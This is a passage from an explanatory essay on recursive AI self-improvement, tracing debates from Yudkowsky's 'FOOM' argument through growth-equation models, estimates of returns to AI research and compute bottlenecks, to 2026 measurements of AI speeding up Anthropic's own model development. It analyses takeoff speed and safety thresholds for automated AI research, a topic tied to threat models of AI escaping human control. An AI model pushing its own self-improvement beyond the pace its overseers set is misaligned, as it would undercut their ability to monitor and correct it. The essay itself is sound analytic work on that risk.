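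The historical argument has a gap. People's brains stayed much the same, but the number of people grew enormously, and so did the number doing research. We therefore can't infer from the exponential progress of a growing workforce what a constant one would have achieved.

### What the equation allows

The equation dy/dt = m·y<sup>p</sup> covers all the cases Yudkowsky had in mind. The variable y is the AI's ability, m sets the overall speed, and p is how strongly ability speeds up further progress. If p is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast, and its ability grows exponentially. If p is above 1, its ability becomes infinite after a finite time. If p is below 1, its ability grows as a power of time, t<sup>1/(1−p)</sup>, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

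Each doubling takes 2<sup>1−p</sup> times as long as the last. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

| p | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years | Continues, with ever longer doublings |
| 0.9 | 1.9 years | 14 years | Continues, with ever longer doublings |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | Continues at the same rate |
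| 1.1 | 6 months | 7.5 years | Becomes infinite after 15 years |
| 1.5 | 16 days | 3.3 years | Becomes infinite after 3.4 years |

Yudkowsky was right that a steady exponential is a special case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also calls it a knife-edge between growth that slows and growth that accelerates. But a takeoff can be soft without being exponential, as long as it takes years or decades. With p from 0.9 to 1.1, a thousandfold gain takes between 7 and 14 years. The difference between these cases becomes large only after many more doublings, as it did with Fermi's pile.

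Growth doesn't flatline when p is below 1, either. For p = 1/2, the version with feedback (t²/4) overtakes the original (√t) after about 2.5 units of time, and after 100 units it has reached 2,500 while the original has reached 10. This contradicts Yudkowsky's remark, in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, that feedback slows a process with sublinear returns. Feedback speeds up even logarithmic growth, another of his examples. The climb from 2.7 to 10 takes y = log t about 22,000 units of time without feedback and about four with it.

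The remark is true only while the AI contributes less than one unit of progress per unit of time. Such an AI would be a worse researcher than the people it replaces, which is a real possibility early on.

### The human timescale as a target

Yudkowsky also made a claim about m rather than p. In a comment, he wrote that his analysis amounted only to the prediction that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole". He thought a self-improving AI would probably be either too slow for us to notice or too fast for us to follow, just as most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people and a place like Earth is an anomaly. He didn't think the prediction was very radical when put this way.

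This claim doesn't follow from the equation. An exponential can double every century or every minute, depending on m. One later reader pointed out that m can take any value, that no line separates fast growth from slow, and that Yudkowsky could have tried to estimate m.

In 2013, Yudkowsky argued on physical grounds that minds need not work at human speed. Neurons fire slowly and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he concluded that a mind could in principle think a million times as fast as ours. Such a mind would fit a year of thought into about half a minute, and the time from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death into 21 hours.

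The range of possible takeoff durations is wide, but the part on a human timescale isn't all that small. Suppose we know only that a takeoff will last between an hour and a million years, and we give each factor of ten the same probability. The range from one year to a century then gets about 20%, which makes a soft takeoff less likely than not but still a substantial possibility.

Phil Goetz, a reader of the blog, objected that an AI starts out tied to the human timescale. At first people do all the work of improving it, perhaps for many years, and even a very capable AI would for a time rely on people to build its parts. The initial value of m therefore comes from human researchers, chip factories and training runs. Yudkowsky expected the AI to break away from the human timescale once it could do the research itself. That could happen, but it depends on how soon the slow steps stop limiting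 progress, which we can't learn by counting the possible timescales.

### What readers asked for in 2008

Goetz thought diminishing returns were a much more serious obstacle than Yudkowsky allowed. He argued that knowledge feeds on itself only when people keep applying it to new subjects. Anyone who keeps working on the same problem, such as making faster chips, gets logarithmic returns and needs exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. An AI that kept studying how to improve itself would be in the same position.

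Michael Vassar answered that chips were a poor example. Spending on them had grown exponentially, but their performance had doubled more often, so the industry had been getting more than one doubling of output for each doubling of input. Economists now frame the question in a similar way.

Goetz also objected that the keyhole seems narrow only if the process has no negative feedback. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than a law of diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. His own example was that when an economy does well, governments and companies add rules and paperwork until growth slows. But he attributed this to human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and asked why an AI wouldn't remove whatever was holding it back. One commenter replied that more capable societies also become more complex, so their members always have slightly too little intelligence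 to foresee the effects of what they do. An AI might likewise find each new version of itself harder to understand than the last.

Yudkowsky had said that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff. Goetz asked how he could then say that it might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky compared the problem to the asteroid Apophis. Astronomers may not know exactly where it will go, but they can estimate the size of the keyhole, the small region it would have to pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is fair, but astronomers know the range of paths the asteroid might take and how likely each one is, and Yudkowsky had no such range for AI. Goetz said he could accept that a FOOM was probable, but that calling it almost inevitable required equations with specific numbers.

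### Early attempts at precision

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the condition for an explosion more exactly in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He argued that Good's loop requires the "proportionality thesis", that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% smarter than the last, the 25th is about eleven times as smart as the original. If each percentage gain is only half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence levels off about 21% above the original.

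The thesis counts generations rather than time. If each generation needs a six-month training run, 25 of them take more than twelve years.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper took up the same condition under the name "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind gets at improving itself when it puts its abilities into self-improvement. He used the nuclear pile's multiplication factor, k, to describe three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as he took it to be in the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate for everyone. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 even if we count only improvements the AI can make quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

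His argument for a fizzle assumes logarithmic returns. An AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gains log(w), and if it reinvests the gain, it gets log(w + log(w)). With a million units of work, the gain is about 13.8 units. Reinvesting those units increases the gain by only about one part in a million. But this assumes that the AI works once and then reinvests only its small gain. If it keeps working for another year, it adds that year's work too. Logarithmic returns would then make its progress very slow but would not stop it.

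Yudkowsky listed evidence on both sides. In chess, exponentially more computing power brings only a steady rise in a program's rating. But by his figures, Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 at 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Rybka 3 reached about 3,200 at 2.4 billion. Better software had added about 500 points with a fifth of the computing power. He also suspected that science was producing exponentially more papers but roughly the same amount of progress each year.

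He concluded that no single law of growth covered all these cases. He asked researchers to write down the curves their views implied, discard those that history contradicted, and see what the rest predicted. He now called the question an open problem, a much more cautious position than in 2008, when he thought history had almost excluded a soft takeoff.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the optimization power that people and the system apply to it, divided by its recalcitrance, or how strongly it resists improvement. Suppose the AI does all the work itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to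 intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount every year.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low for an AI near human level, because it could read the world's libraries and run on more hardware. He considered a takeoff lasting decades improbable. But recalcitrance is only a name for the unknown quantity, and the formula fits slow and fast takeoffs equally well.

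### Thorstad's case against

David Thorstad, another philosopher, gave a systematic reply to Chalmers and Bostrom in "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024). He disputed the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argued that a claim this unusual needs very good evidence, and that several considerations count against it. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A single component that stops improving can hold back the whole system. Physical limits and scarce resources eventually slow any growth. Performance also tends to rise much more slowly than the computing power used, as in chess programs.

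Yudkowsky would say that he was only predicting that AI would miss the narrow range between fizzling and exploding, but almost everything we know about technological growth comes from within that range. This evidence is a strong objection to a FOOM that takes weeks, but a weaker one to the claim that AI research will speed up a good deal.

Physical limits give little reason to expect an early stop. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that such limits would hardly matter if they lay far above human ability, and he later estimated that each operation in a brain gives off about a million times as much heat as physics requires. The comparison with chess also gives little reason to expect one, because it describes a fixed program on more hardware, whereas the chess program Rybka played much better than Deep Blue on less hardware.

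Thorstad's remaining points, about ideas and bottlenecks, are harder to answer in general terms. Improvements to AI very likely get harder to find. An explosion is still possible if the productivity of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, so the argument depends on how large the two effects are.

### One number for the returns

Economists and AI researchers now often express the comparison as r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency means how much an AI developer can do with a fixed amount of computing power.

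Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling also needs more work, by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows that each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2 the ratio is 0.89, so doublings get shorter, and with r = 0.7 it is 1.35, so they get longer. The threshold is r = 1. (If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, every ratio moves closer to 1, but the threshold stays where it is.)

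The next table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 13 years |
| 1 | The same length | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 8 months |

None of these would be a FOOM on Yudkowsky's original timescale. A high r makes growth accelerate, but it doesn't determine how fast growth starts. At r = 1.2, the infinite series of doublings takes about nine times as long as the first one, so the first doubling would have to take little more than two days for the series to finish in three weeks.

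Nicholas Bloom and colleagues provided much of the evidence on diminishing returns in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). They found that keeping up Moore's Law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Chips are the usual example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their r was around 5, because transistor counts doubled more than twenty times over that period while effort doubled only about four times. Vassar had therefore been right about chips. In Yudkowsky's story of chip engineers who run on their own chips, an r of 5 would stretch the infinite series of doublings from 36 months to about 42. For the American economy as a whole, however, the paper's figures imply an r of only about a third.

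These results also show that smooth exponential progress in the past is compatible with a fizzle, contrary to an argument Yudkowsky made in 2013. He claimed that any regular curve of difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers had made less than exponential progress. That is true only if the number of engineers is constant. If research effort triples every year and r is 0.7, efficiency still rises 2.2-fold every year. With the same r, AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips would take longer to achieve each successive doubling of efficiency.

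Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho looked at software directly in "Estimating Idea Production" (2024). Their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for image recognition programs. They stressed that the data were poor.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used estimates of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought. They concluded that the feedback was probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so the first AIs able to do all of AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more chips. In a second report that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought such an explosion was about 60% likely to compress more than three years of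 AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten years into less than one.

### How firm the estimates are

When growth is steady, r can be calculated by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of both. Staff numbers at the leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Salaries account for perhaps a third of the cost of developing a model, so total effort has roughly tripled each year. Estimates of efficiency growth vary much more, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a leading one. The table shows the value of r for each efficiency estimate.

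| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

This table implies a fizzle or an explosion depending on which row is used. The low figures come from studies of how efficiently developers train models on text, while the highest also counts gains from later stages of development, so they don't measure quite the same thing.

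*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives further reasons to be cautious about existing estimates of r. The estimates measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on how efficiently the trained model works, and the returns may differ. Computing power also grew rapidly over the period the estimates cover, so some gains they attribute to software may have come from hardware. For example, the transformer helps large models far more than small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, improvements like this would help less than they did in the past, so the true r for an explosion in software alone could be lower than the estimates suggest.

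While people still do much of the research, an r above 1 is also not enough for growth to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how strongly better algorithms raise an AI's capabilities and by how strongly those capabilities raise research effort. Growth sustains itself only if the product is above 1. For example, if r is 1.2 but doubling the software's efficiency raises research effort by only 30%, the product is about 0.45 and each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

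They say that for progress to sustain itself, a one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is 9% per point for the period since developers began using coding agents. On these figures, progress isn't yet sustaining itself, though they think the effect has been growing.

They also show how an acceleration could be real but brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. However much AI improves that one, the total computing power needed can fall by at most half. Some programs also have little room for improvement. One that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. AI might therefore go through a series of growth spurts, each ending when AI has used up the improvements it is good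 at finding.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The calculation of r assumes that adding AI researchers can always speed up research. But AI research also involves experiments, which need chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million brilliant AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of computing power when the elasticity is above 1, but below 1 the two are complements, and extra thinking can speed up research only to a limit. The table shows how much faster research would go with more AI researchers and the same computing power for experiments, using a standard formula in which the two start out equally important.

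| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 11 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 2.6 | 35 times | 3,200 times | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this number. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly towards computing power, researchers and computing power are probably easy to substitute for each other.

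On this basis they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would be more than high enough to allow an explosion. But larger models need larger experiments. Although each calculation had become cheaper, an experiment close to the size of the best current model had become more expensive. When they counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

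The two results disagree sharply, and we can't tell from the data which is right. For example, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, and a constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity. But if the true ratio changed over the years, as it probably did, both of Whitfill and Wu's results could be wrong.

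Which of the two versions applies depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. A team that can predict the behaviour of a large model from one a thousandth of its size can run a thousand tests with the resources needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant thousandfold saving doesn't remove the bottleneck. It would help if AI researchers became steadily better at such predictions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that AI might also find ways to run each experiment with fewer resources, or improvements it can work out without experiments. These are plausible, but small tests may miss important improvements, as they did not clearly show the transformer's main advantage.

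The formula may be misleading over such a large range. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that complementary inputs would stop an acceleration at some point, but that nobody has a good estimate of when. Whitfill suggested in an online discussion that substitution might be easy at first and become harder later, in which case progress could "foom for a bit" and then fizzle. Even with a ceiling, the acceleration can be large enough to matter. If software efficiency now triples every year, it doubles about every seven and a half months. Research 16 times as fast would at first cut this to two weeks.

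Training time is a separate obstacle, because each new generation of AI may take months to train. Forethought thinks better algorithms could shorten training. But a developer that uses a more efficient algorithm to train the same model in half the time can't also use that efficiency to train a better model, so faster rounds would bring smaller gains.

The newest estimate separates efficiency from capability, two kinds of progress that r combines. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in the usual models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. In his own model, research consists of many tasks, AI can do only some of them, and an explosion needs high returns on both efficiency and capability. Greater efficiency lets a developer run more AI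 researchers on the tasks AI can do, but the tasks left to people eventually limit progress. Greater capability lets AI take over more tasks, but without more efficiency, the same computing power has to cover all of them.

Tadepalli estimated the returns on capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He based this on the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. He estimated the returns on efficiency, which correspond to r, at only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from each input's uncertainty range, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress did, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so the 49% is probably too high if those bottlenecks are serious.

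An r of 1.07 is so close to the threshold that the central estimate hardly matters. If the first doubling takes three months and nothing else slows progress, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about nine months at the upper end of the interval and about 900 years at the lower end.

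## How much AI has sped up AI research

Most estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all AI research. By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at the leading developers for researchers to start measuring the feedback loop directly. The best estimate covers one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because of AI. AI is therefore speeding up its own development, but the evidence doesn't yet show that the loop can keep accelerating by itself.

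### Why large gains shrink

An AI helps build the next model in several steps. The AI writes code, the code completes a task, many tasks make up an experiment, and a few experiments lead to improvements that developers build into a better model. Developers publish many figures about the early steps because code is easy to count, but the feedback loop is complete only when the work produces a better model.

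Speeding up part of the work usually speeds up the whole by less, for the same reason that speeding up one of Hanson's twenty modules saves so little time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the general formula. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. A ten-hour job then takes five and a half hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast.

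The gain shrinks further at later steps. If progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, making the researchers 1.8 times as fast makes that progress about 1.35 times as fast (the square root of 1.8). If better algorithms account for half of the yearly improvement in models and extra computing power for the other half, the tenfold gain in coding makes models improve only about 17% faster.

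Those shares are only illustrative. Researchers also change what they do when a task takes less effort, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for. They may run a hundred tests that nobody would have bothered to program by hand. These extra tests have some value, though probably less on average than the ones researchers would have programmed anyway.

### Code and short tasks

According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, although Anthropic cautioned that this overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware pointed out that all these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

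As Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. If an engineer used to spend four hours writing a program and one hour checking it, an AI that writes it instantly makes the job at most five times as fast, and less than that if the AI's code takes longer to check.

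Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Mythos Preview's speedup is impressive, but the code evidently had a lot of room for improvement. Experts have already spent years improving the code that trains leading models, so a similar gain there is unlikely.

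METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tried a harder version of the problem using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. A 33-fold speedup requires about 350 successive gains of 1%, so the whole effort would have taken roughly 5,600 hours if that rate held throughout.

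METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and let them spend up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that a 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labour, so $10,000 would have paid people to make about four such gains.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, to illustrate the common observation that AI has so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. The comparison fits the two tests well, because an AI can hugely improve code that nobody has optimized and still add little to code that experts have worked on for years.

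### Measured and reported productivity

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by timing people at their normal work. METR did this in a 2025 randomized trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

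The tools in that trial, mainly a code editor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now very old. METR published a follow-up with newer ones in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. Many programmers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true gain was probably larger. METR concluded that the design no longer worked well, because too few people would agree to give up AI for half their tasks.

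The finding about self-deception is still relevant, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies is what staff believe. Anthropic reported in the spring that Mythos Preview made its employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI help if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was this useful.

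By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model were reporting a gain of about twelve times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because employees had given them with little thought in informal Slack polls, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an earlier review of an Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) criticized the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

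### From code to research

Outside AI companies, AI has increased coding much more than it has increased finished software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise in proportion, which suggests that people valued the new releases less than the old ones, so even the 30% may overstate the benefit.

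Research has a similar gap between doing the work and producing something worth having. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that the main remaining obstacle was judging what to try and what a result means, rather than engineering.

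OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still direct the work and set the priorities. The claim relies on OpenAI's own measurements. According to Help Net Security, over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene.

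OpenAI's researchers clearly find agents worth paying for. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a chart from an OpenAI report in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. He guessed that the steep rise after July came from access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. At $600 a day, a researcher would spend about $150,000 in 250 working days. But these figures don't measure how much more research OpenAI gets for the money.

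Anthropic has tried to measure research more directly with its R&D Automation Index. By this measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

Even if we accept the 26%, Amdahl's law implies only a modest speedup. If the figure is a share of working time and the tasks Claude leads now take people no time, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come mostly from AI helping with tasks that people still lead.

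### The pace of one company

None of these measurements shows whether AI makes the next model arrive sooner or turn out better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt to find out. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and use of AI, including results for unreleased models.

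METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That rate amounts to about two years of progress per year. For comparison, a FOOM that made thirty years of progress in three weeks would be about 500 times as fast as normal.

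METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the speedup. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, this guess implies that it would have been about 1.2 without AI, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

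Outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended that decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to verify. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but all the internal data it used here came from Anthropic.

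The result also depends on the method of analysis. The table gives the main estimates of how fast Anthropic's models, or AI models generally, were improving compared with the earlier trend. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites the estimate from the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's range and its result for all developers.

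| Estimate | Compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the report on Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, in the report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, including Anthropic's newest unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR, under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR saw two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case its recent progress would look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do.

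Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which AI also learns best, so it may exaggerate improvement on other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But METR thought it could be underestimating future progress if AI takes over more research tasks.

Public models show much less sign of acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's own index rose steadily, by about 14 points a year, from September 2024 to 1 September 2026. thezvi observes that Anthropic's public models, taken alone, could show a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this jump may have come partly from an unusually large model or from tuning to Anthropic's internal tests.

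Unreleased models could explain the difference, but the public trend would stay flat only if Anthropic's wait before release had grown or the speedup were too recent to appear in it. If Anthropic always waited six months to release a model, the public trend would lag the internal one but eventually rise just as steeply. A longer wait and a recent speedup are both plausible, because METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

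Anthropic had been more cautious in public than METR. In its August risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September it still reported no sustained doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the August report that was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

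The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically unimportant, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning line.

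### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra also worked backwards, from faster progress to the help that researchers must be getting. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power, and AI research directly speeds up only the improvement in algorithms. For progress to become twice as fast overall, algorithms would therefore have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widened this range to between 2 and 3 times because METR's estimates are uncertain and AI may not account for the whole speedup.

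She then assumed that progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers and on experiments. If the computing power for experiments stays the same, the gain in researchers' speed must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Improvements also become harder to find, so researchers need more and more help to maintain a faster pace. She arrived at a very rough figure of 10 times, and noticed that it was close to the 12 times Anthropic's staff had reported.

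The agreement may be a coincidence, since METR gave the staff polls little weight and the square depends entirely on her assumption about experiments. Also, by Amdahl's law, researchers can become ten times as fast only if AI leaves at most a tenth of their work at its old speed. It would have to help a great deal with choosing experiments, interpreting results and coordinating with colleagues. That much help is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that people still guide most of the research, although an assistant can save time on a task without leading it.

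A smaller gain is enough if Anthropic can get more out of the same experiments. For example, better agents might stop failed tests early or fix mistakes before a long run, so the same chips would produce more useful results. Cotra's calculation would then count progress from better use of computing power as progress from faster researchers. AI would have caused the progress either way, but we would learn less about how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

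### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on Epoch AI's index adds about 9% to research productivity, roughly three-fifths of the 15% needed for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power.

Five successive gains of 15% double research productivity (1.15<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2.01), so the threshold implies that doubling research effort eventually raises the index by about five points. At 15% a point, those five points double research effort again, and the loop continues. At 9% a point, they raise it by only 54%, or about 0.6 of a doubling, so the loop's k, in the terms of Fermi's pile, is about 0.6.

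A loop this weak can still have a large effect, just as Fermi's pile became more active while k was still below 1. If staff and computing power keep growing steadily, a loop with a constant k below 1 eventually makes software efficiency grow 1/(1 − k) times as fast as it would without AI's help.

| k | Eventual growth of software efficiency, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times as fast |
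| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

The 9% result is therefore compatible with METR's finding that progress has doubled. AI could double the pace of research and then keep it there for years, as long as the company kept hiring people and buying chips. We can't tell from METR's finding alone whether k is above 1.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a quantity much like k, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. It adds that the opposite mistake is also possible, because a loop can pass its threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

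METR's estimate compares a line before October 2025 with a steeper line after it. If AI has only raised the pace, the new line should stay roughly straight, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would keep bending it upwards. Anthropic trains only a few major models a year, so a year of data can't distinguish the two very well, though a longer trend could eventually settle the question. A sudden change in October 2025 is also a little strange for a feedback loop that should strengthen gradually, and METR thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the change at first.

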